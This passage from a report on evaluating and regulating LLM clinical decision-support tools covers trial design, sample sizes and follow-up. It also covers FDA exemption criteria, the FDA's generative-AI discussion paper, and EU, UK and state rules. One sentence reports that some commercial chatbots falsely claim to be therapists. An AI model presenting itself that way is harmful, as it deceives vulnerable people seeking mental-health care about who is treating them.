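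Clinicians in the same building also talk to each other, so the tool's advice can spread between groups. Randomizing whole hospitals largely prevents this, but it leaves even fewer units to randomize, and hospitals differ more than clinicians do. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool and switches to it on a randomly chosen date, so researchers can also compare each hospital with itself before and after the switch. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* used this design for software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans. The design suits a health service that already intends to give everyone the tool, but researchers have to separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same months.

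### How many patients a trial needs

A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. For two groups with outcome rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

About 30% to 40% of patients recover on their first antidepressant, according to *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*. A trial would need about 350 patients per group to detect a rise in remission from 30% to 40% (7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01).

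This assumes that the patients are independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, and the intracluster correlation measures how similar, from 0 (no more alike than patients of different clinicians) to 1 (identical). To account for this, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician. The table applies this to the depression example and to a trial like the Kenyan one that aims to cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%.

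| | Depression | Primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per group if independent | about 350 | about 10,800 |
| Patients per clinician | 20 | 90 |
| Intracluster correlation | 0.05 | 0.0056 |
| Multiplier | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Patients per group when clinicians are the units | about 690 | about 16,200 |
| Clinicians per group | about 35 | about 180 |

Agweyu and colleagues assumed the multiplier of 1.5. Their trial had about 4,700 patients per group, far too few to detect a cut of this size.

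Enrolling for longer would not have solved the problem, because each extra patient of the same clinician adds less information than the one before. With a correlation of 0.0056, 51 clinicians cannot provide more information than about 9,100 independent patients (51 / 0.0056), however many people they treat. A larger trial would need more clinicians. A similar limit applies to LingBao, which has only ten hospitals per group. Even with a correlation of 0.01, its 3,000 patients would provide only as much information as about 1,200 independent patients.

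The depression trial looks more feasible, but recruiting 20 patients per clinician is ambitious. In AID-ME, 20 of the 47 clinicians recruited nobody, and the rest averaged 2.7 patients. At that rate, a trial would need about 140 recruiting clinicians per group. A 10-point rise in remission is also a lot to expect from better drug choice alone. Detecting a 5-point rise, from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,400 patients per group before adjusting for clustering.

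### What to measure, and for how long

Fourteen days of follow-up is reasonable for a fever or a chest infection, but far too short for most neurological and psychiatric conditions. The following measures might suit some common uses.

| Patients | Main outcomes | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Acute stroke | Disability, brain hemorrhage | 90 days |
| First seizure | Further seizures, injuries, drug treatment of people without epilepsy | 1 to 2 years |
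| Migraine | Headache days per month | 3 to 6 months |
| Depression | Remission, then relapse | 12 weeks, then a year |
| Bipolar disorder | New episodes, hospital admissions | At least a year |

For the man who collapsed at work, a trial would need a review of his diagnosis at the end as well as a seizure count, because two seizure-free years on a drug might only mean that he never had epilepsy. The reviewer would have to be someone who does not know which trial group he was in.

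In depression, the outcome depends on what patients report, so their hopes can affect it. AID-ME guarded well against this by keeping both patients and raters unaware of who was in which group. It also used a separate diagnostic interview to exclude people with bipolar disorder. This made the results easier to interpret, but the trial cannot show what would happen to the 45-year-old woman if her depression were actually bipolar. A trial of a tool for ordinary clinics should enroll patients on the diagnosis their own clinician made, and count episodes of mania as harm. Suicide is the most important outcome, but it is too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to detect a difference.

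Trials that use process measures, such as time to treatment or the share of patients who get recommended care, need far fewer patients than trials that measure health. Process measures are good evidence when earlier trials have shown that the process itself improves health. Removing a clot sooner after a stroke is one of the clearest cases, but even there the benefit can be hard to detect. In *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, a before-and-after study of imaging software, the time from scan to clot removal at smaller stroke centers fell from 120 to 99 minutes, but patients' outcomes did not differ. The time saved may well have helped a few patients, but too few to detect in a study of about 900. Earlier trials have not shown that fuller notes improve health, so they are a much weaker substitute for measuring it.

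### When the model changes before the trial ends

Some people argue that trials of LLMs are pointless because the model will be out of date by the time the results appear. Agweyu and colleagues accept part of this argument and call their result a "temporal benchmark". Their trial finished enrolling in July 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. GOLDEN BRIDGE II finished enrolling in June 2023, and its results appeared in *The BMJ* in March 2026.

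Much of that delay comes after patient follow-up ends. The Kenyan team enrolled patients for 12 weeks and needed two more to follow them up, then took almost a year to analyze, write up and publish the results. Researchers could release the main result within weeks of the last follow-up, as the GOLDEN BRIDGE II team partly did by presenting theirs at a conference in 2024. A 12-week depression trial with enough clinicians could then report within about a year. Even then, the model in a first-seizure tool will probably be replaced before follow-up ends.

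A trial of an earlier version of a model can still identify problems that a newer version will not fix by itself, for example if clinicians fully follow only a fifth of the serious alerts. The trial is less useful for estimating the new version's benefit or safety.

Flu vaccine manufacturers change the strains regularly without running a new trial that measures illness each time, partly because a blood test of the immune response gives some idea of whether the new version will work. A hospital could likewise accept a new model without a new trial if it did at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of cases. However, nobody has yet shown that better scores on such cases lead to healthier patients, and the Kenyan results are a reason to doubt it. Testing this would require several trials that recorded both the models' scores and patients' health.

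A platform trial could test successive LLM tools. It keeps the same clinics, a shared control group and one method of follow-up for years, while researchers add new tools and drop those that fail. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments in this way. Each new version of an LLM could enter once it had passed an offline test, and researchers would not have to set up a new trial. They would have to compare each version with control patients from the same months, because care also changes over time. They would also need a supply of clinicians who had not used an earlier version, because those who had would carry over what they learned from it.

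Alternatively, a trial can let the tool update as it would in normal use, under rules fixed beforehand. The trial then measures the effect of giving clinicians a maintained service, which is closer to what a hospital buys. But if the result is disappointing, researchers may not be able to tell which version caused it.

Both designs depend on an exact record of what each clinician used. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for reporting trials of AI, covers the version of the system, how it received its data, what it displayed and how its output contributed to decisions. Both AID-ME and the Kenyan trial followed it. The Kenyan team published their full prompt and named the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they had begun enrolling patients on April 22. Readers can't tell whether the model changed during the first weeks or the label is slightly wrong.

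## What regulators require

A company can sell some decision-support tools in the United States without giving a regulator any evidence that they work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but since 2016 federal law has excluded some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. The exclusion depends on what the maker intends the software to do, not on whether it uses an LLM.

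### When a US tool is a medical device

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a medical device only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
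2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients or caregivers fails here.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

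The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies where the FDA plans to enforce the law. The agency issued it on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29.

A tool that names one diagnosis or treatment, rather than a list, still fails the third criterion. But the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the guidance leaves out how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

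The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion, where the 2022 guidance put it, to the fourth. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that critics of the earlier placement had objected that the law contains no such rule. The limit now falls under the fourth criterion because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms the move. It makes little practical difference, because a tool has to meet all four criteria and one meant for urgent decisions still fails.

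The FDA justifies the limit by citing automation bias, which it expects to increase when a clinician has to act quickly. It counts two kinds of error: following bad advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete. The physicians in Pakistan who missed planted errors were working through written cases, not treating emergencies, so a tool can meet the FDA's test on urgency and still mislead its users.

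Small changes in what a tool does can decide whether the FDA will oversee it. The examples below come from the guidance.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA will oversee it as a device |
|---|---|
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences | Does the same but also analyzes PET brain scans |
| Summarizes a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis | Does the same but also analyzes the image |
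| Suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart and blood vessel disease | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |

### Three tools under the four criteria

A tool that suggests antidepressants from a psychiatrist's notes could count as a device or be exempt. It reads text rather than scans, and a ranked list of options meets the third criterion, so its status depends largely on what the psychiatrist sees next to the list. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments using the results of clinical studies. The FDA counts it as a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings on the drug labels. In a nearly identical example for cancer drugs, the software provides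 this information, and the FDA treats it as exempt.

Of the three versions of the venlafaxine recommendation described earlier, the one with a guideline passage and dated chart entries comes closest to qualifying. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data used. This may be difficult for a company that builds on a commercial LLM and doesn't know what data the model was trained on.

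Another problem with the bare version, "switch to venlafaxine", is that it names only one drug. It would be hard to argue that only one treatment is appropriate when specialists so often choose different treatments for the same case of depression. A tool that warns of suicide within the next day would probably be a device too, because it resembles the 24-hour prediction in the table.

Software that interprets brain scans is a device because it analyzes medical images. The FDA gives the example of software that distinguishes strokes caused by a clot from those caused by bleeding. The FDA's reasoning about ECG waveforms should also apply to EEG recordings. A tool could instead use a sentence from a neurologist's written EEG report, such as "no epileptic discharges," without analyzing a signal. Such a tool might be exempt, but it would repeat any mistake in the report.

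The FDA treats a tool that advises on clot-dissolving treatment in acute stroke as a device even if the tool does not analyze scans. In the FDA's example, the software takes a score that a radiologist has already assigned to a head CT and indicates whether to start a specific drug. It fails the third and fourth criteria for exemption because it gives a specific instruction for an urgent decision. A tool that searches the notes for reasons not to give the drug would probably also be a device. Warnings about contraindications are normally exempt, but during a stroke the team has little time to check them.

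### Exempt tools need no proof before launch

If a tool meets all four criteria, its maker does not need FDA clearance, and the FDA does not check the tool's accuracy before clinicians start using it. The guidance recommends that the maker describe its validation studies to users, but a weak study would not keep the tool off the market. A psychiatrist could therefore use a tool that its maker has tested only on vignettes.

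General chatbots also largely escape review because their makers don't sell them as medical devices. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer it interviewed, said most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She added that nobody wants to be the guinea pig, and many companies are sticking to administrative work or established guidelines until the rules are clearer.

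The exemption has some merit. The FDA does not review textbooks or guidelines before doctors read them, and requiring clearance for every tool that quotes a guideline would keep useful software from clinicians. But unlike a textbook, a large language model tool also selects which facts in a patient's chart are relevant. The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will notice when it is wrong, and the experiments on explanations provide only weak support for this.

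### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The FDA has given a few generative tools "breakthrough" status, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays. That status helps a company through review but does not authorize it to sell the tool.

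The spokesperson's statement seems to conflict with the FDA's December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, its maker says it is the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

The disagreement is probably about what counts as the device. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. The patient's clinician sets the treatment plan and a fixed algorithm calculates each dose, so any LLM in the product does not choose the treatment. Whichever description is right, UpDoc is not a precedent for an LLM that independently recommends a diagnosis or a drug.

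UpDoc also shows how little clinical evidence a device review may involve. Its maker used the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin system called d-Nav. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. Relying on this evidence is defensible for software that follows a doctor's dosing plan, but software that recommends antidepressants has no accepted formula to follow. Even if the FDA cleared such software, a hospital would still need to check whether anyone had tested it on patients.

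### Changes to a device after clearance

A company generally needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can make changes that the FDA has accepted in advance without a new clearance. UpDoc's plan covers updates such as new insulin products, extra languages and different ways of entering data. Each update must pass all its software tests and keep the fixed dosing logic.

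The listed changes do not include replacing the model that conducts the conversation. For an LLM that advises psychiatrists, this would be the most important change, and the device maker may not control when it happens. A cautious company would therefore negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends. Exempt tools have no FDA clearance to update, so hospitals must rely on their contracts and their own tests.

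### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper presents ideas for regulation without addressing whether the FDA already has the legal authority to carry them out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance documents took several years.

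The paper proposes judging risk by both how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing someone towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting entirely alone. According to Innolitics, a firm that sells regulatory services, the paper ranks software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision as lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision. Software that only gives advice can also rank as high risk, for example when it tells someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department.

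A ranked list of antidepressants for a psychiatrist would probably fall below an instruction to start a clot-dissolving drug, but its exact position is hard to determine. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each position would require. The paper also does not match the positions to the FDA's three existing device classes or settle which functions count as devices.

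#### Testing competence

The FDA doubts that it can test generative AI the way it tests ordinary software, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to sample. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency is considering an approach loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. A device would go through benchmarking (standard tests without patients) and then "clinical confirmation". The tests would cover the finished product as clinicians use it, not the underlying model alone.

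Innolitics lists ten things that benchmarking might cover. Three concern safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication. Two concern whether results hold across repeated runs, rewordings, and groups of patients, and the last is completing multi-step tasks safely. Testing these would be much better than relying on an exam score. For example, the intake model that ended its interviews too early would have failed on gathering information, however high its score on psychiatric knowledge.

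For clinical confirmation, the FDA suggests five methods, most of which researchers already use in neurology and psychiatry:

- tests on data from past patients
- shadow deployment, which is another name for a silent run
- interviews with actors who play patients
- clinicians' judgments of the tool's output on real cases
- prospective studies, including randomized trials in some cases

The FDA suggests that some devices might not need a prospective study. This makes sense for a low-risk tool, but the other four methods mostly measure whether the output is correct. The Kenyan trials suggest that apparently better decisions may not make patients healthier.

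The paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice" when a question has no single right answer. The median clinician is a low standard for depression, because a tool could meet it and still be wrong about many patients. The paper would also allow an LLM to judge the answers if it were independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. This would make large tests cheaper, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the tested model, so clinicians would need to check a sample of its judgments.

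In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for checks that device makers already perform. She thinks the FDA should first explain how companies should specify what a generative device must do, since the criteria for passing those checks depend on that specification.

#### Less proof before launch, more monitoring after it

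The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a tool launches in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies could rerun the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favors this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that appear only in use. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will make the trade, because the agency has suggested similar ones for other devices and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

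Monitoring works best when mistakes are frequent and quick to recognize. Suppose an antidepressant tool gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases and clinicians review 100 random outputs a month. Even if they recognized every dangerous output they reviewed, they would have a 37% chance of finding none in the first month (0.99 to the power of 100) and would need about three months to be 95% sure of finding at least one. If the tool missed an old manic episode because nobody had recorded it, the reviewers would miss it too, and the harm might appear only when the patient became manic.

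Relying on monitoring after launch in place of some premarket evidence seems more suitable for a stroke tool that reads scans, where a specialist can check the answer the next day, than for a tool that advises on depression. However, the stroke tool's mistakes do more immediate harm, which is a reason to want strong evidence before launch as well. Monitoring is a useful addition to premarket studies in both neurology and psychiatry, but it is risky to use it instead of them.

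#### Files on foundation models

Many medical tools run on a foundation model, a general model that another company developed. The FDA's paper suggests that the developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model, and device makers could then cite that file in their own applications. The file might describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and how much warning the developer gives before an update. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the files that gel capsule makers submit to the FDA without revealing their recipes to drug companies.

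Filing would not amount to approval of the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to test the finished tool. Filing is also voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose. A large AI company earns most of its money outside medicine and may see no reason to do the extra work.

### Comments on the paper, and who should be accountable

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they disagree widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It argues that without these, companies could describe similar devices differently, and a slight difference in wording could bring a much heavier regulatory burden. Small differences already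 have this effect to some extent under the four criteria, since displaying a few more documents can turn a device into an exempt tool.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it suggests that software has a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks under the tool's intended use. Such tests are the better starting point for validation, but they could miss what happens when a long conversation drifts away from those tasks. The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not presume that a tool is riskier just because patients use it, while the FDA's paper suggests that patients are less able to check an answer.

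Health care providers are more concerned about who is held responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA), which called for risk-based FDA oversight, published its own liability framework in late October. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework sets out how different parties should share responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. The AMA presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support innovation. The framework is a proposal and does not change the law.

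Providers have a strong case when a doctor could not have found the fault. A psychiatrist, for example, cannot tell that a company changed its model overnight. Their case is weaker when the clinician had the relevant information, such as a chart entry next to the recommendation showing that the patient took a drug for only a week. Hospitals also make choices that neither developers nor doctors control, such as which records the tool can read. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working and that health care institutions should vet them and use them responsibly. That division seems sensible but would be hard to apply if a contract lets the vendor update the tool without telling the hospital.

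### The November 2025 advisory committee

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Experts at the meeting raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, according to MedTech Dive. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of LLM users had used one for mental health.

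These concerns are mainly about software that talks to patients, so they are of limited help in judging a tool that advises a psychiatrist. The FDA's planned guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices may be more relevant. The agency's device center has put it on its list of work for the current fiscal year but has not yet published it. If the guidance covers diagnosis, the FDA will have to decide what reference standard it accepts for depression.

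### The European Union

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. A program that only stores records or performs a simple search is not a device. The same tool for choosing antidepressants could therefore be exempt in the United States but need an outside review in the EU.

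Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An antidepressant adviser might well belong in class IIb, because the wrong drug can trigger mania. The EU's guidance on software gives image analysis that guides treatment in acute stroke as an example of class III.

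Devices in all of these classes must be assessed before launch by a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation. For software, this covers whether the output is linked to the condition, whether the software processes its data correctly, and whether it achieves the intended result in the intended patients. The maker can often use published studies and existing data, although class III devices normally need a clinical investigation of their own. The regulation does not generally require a randomized trial.

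After launch, the maker has to keep collecting clinical evidence, report serious incidents and have the notified body assess significant changes. Replacing the LLM behind a diagnostic tool would probably count as a significant change.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Most of the tools discussed here fall into this group. Their makers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under the Act, those people should be aware of automation bias in particular. Hospitals' duties include assigning trained staff to oversee the system and monitoring how it works.

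As passed in 2024, the AI Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028. In December, it also proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation that would relax Rule 11 and move medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies these duties directly. A company planning a launch should check which of these changes are in force.

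Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. The FDA hopes to obtain similar information through voluntary files.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older European rules. Under these rules, much decision-support software falls into class I, the lowest-risk class. The maker declares that the product complies and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The product still needs a clinical evaluation, but no outside body has to approve it before launch. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes, which would bring Britain's rules closer to the EU's. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

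Stricter rules for monitoring medical devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers must plan how to monitor their devices in use, look for trends in problems and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The National Health Service in England also has safety standards for health software, which require both the manufacturer and the organization that installs the software to assess and document the clinical risks, whether or not the software is a medical device. For a British psychiatric service, these standards may be a more demanding check than class I registration.

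### US states and professional bodies

Several US states limit what clinicians can do with AI, even when the FDA does not regulate the software. The most relevant law, passed by Illinois in August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and requires them to review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Therapists may still use AI for notes and other support, but they need the patient's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it seems to restrict psychologists more clearly than psychiatrists.

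In 2025, Nevada barred mental health providers from using AI in direct care, but it allows administrative uses such as scheduling and notes that the provider reviews. Texas, whose rule covers medicine in general, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment if they review the resulting records and tell patients about the AI.

None of these laws requires the tool to be accurate. They rely on a professional's review to protect the patient, although experiments on clinicians give reason to doubt that review alone is enough. A therapist in Illinois could lawfully approve a poor plan from an untested tool, and Nevada's law might prevent a therapist from using a well-tested one.

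In its 2024 position statement, the American Psychiatric Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and likewise holds that such tools should support psychiatrists' decisions, not replace them. This principle is sound but gives a psychiatrist little help in choosing between two tools that both claim to follow it.

### The requirements compared

| Jurisdiction | What triggers review | Evidence before launch | Duties after launch |
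|---|---|---|---|
| United States, exempt tool | Nothing, if the software meets all four criteria | None for the FDA; it recommends that makers describe their validation to users | No device duties to the FDA |
| United States, device | A medical purpose and failure on any of the four criteria, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce | Depends on risk and route; a 510(k) may need no clinical study | Report serious problems; get clearance for significant changes outside an agreed plan |
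| European Union | A medical purpose; an outside body reviews class IIa and above | Clinical evaluation, usually with a clinical investigation for class III | Collect clinical evidence, report serious incidents, have significant changes assessed; AI Act duties from August 2027, or 2028 under the proposed delay |
| Great Britain | A medical purpose; much decision-support software is class I, which the maker certifies itself | Clinical evaluation; the NHS in England also requires a safety assessment | Monitor the device and report serious incidents to the MHRA |
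| Illinois, Nevada and Texas | A clinician's use of AI in care that the state law covers | None | Professional review in Illinois and Texas, disclosure to patients in Texas, and a ban on direct mental health care by AI in Nevada |
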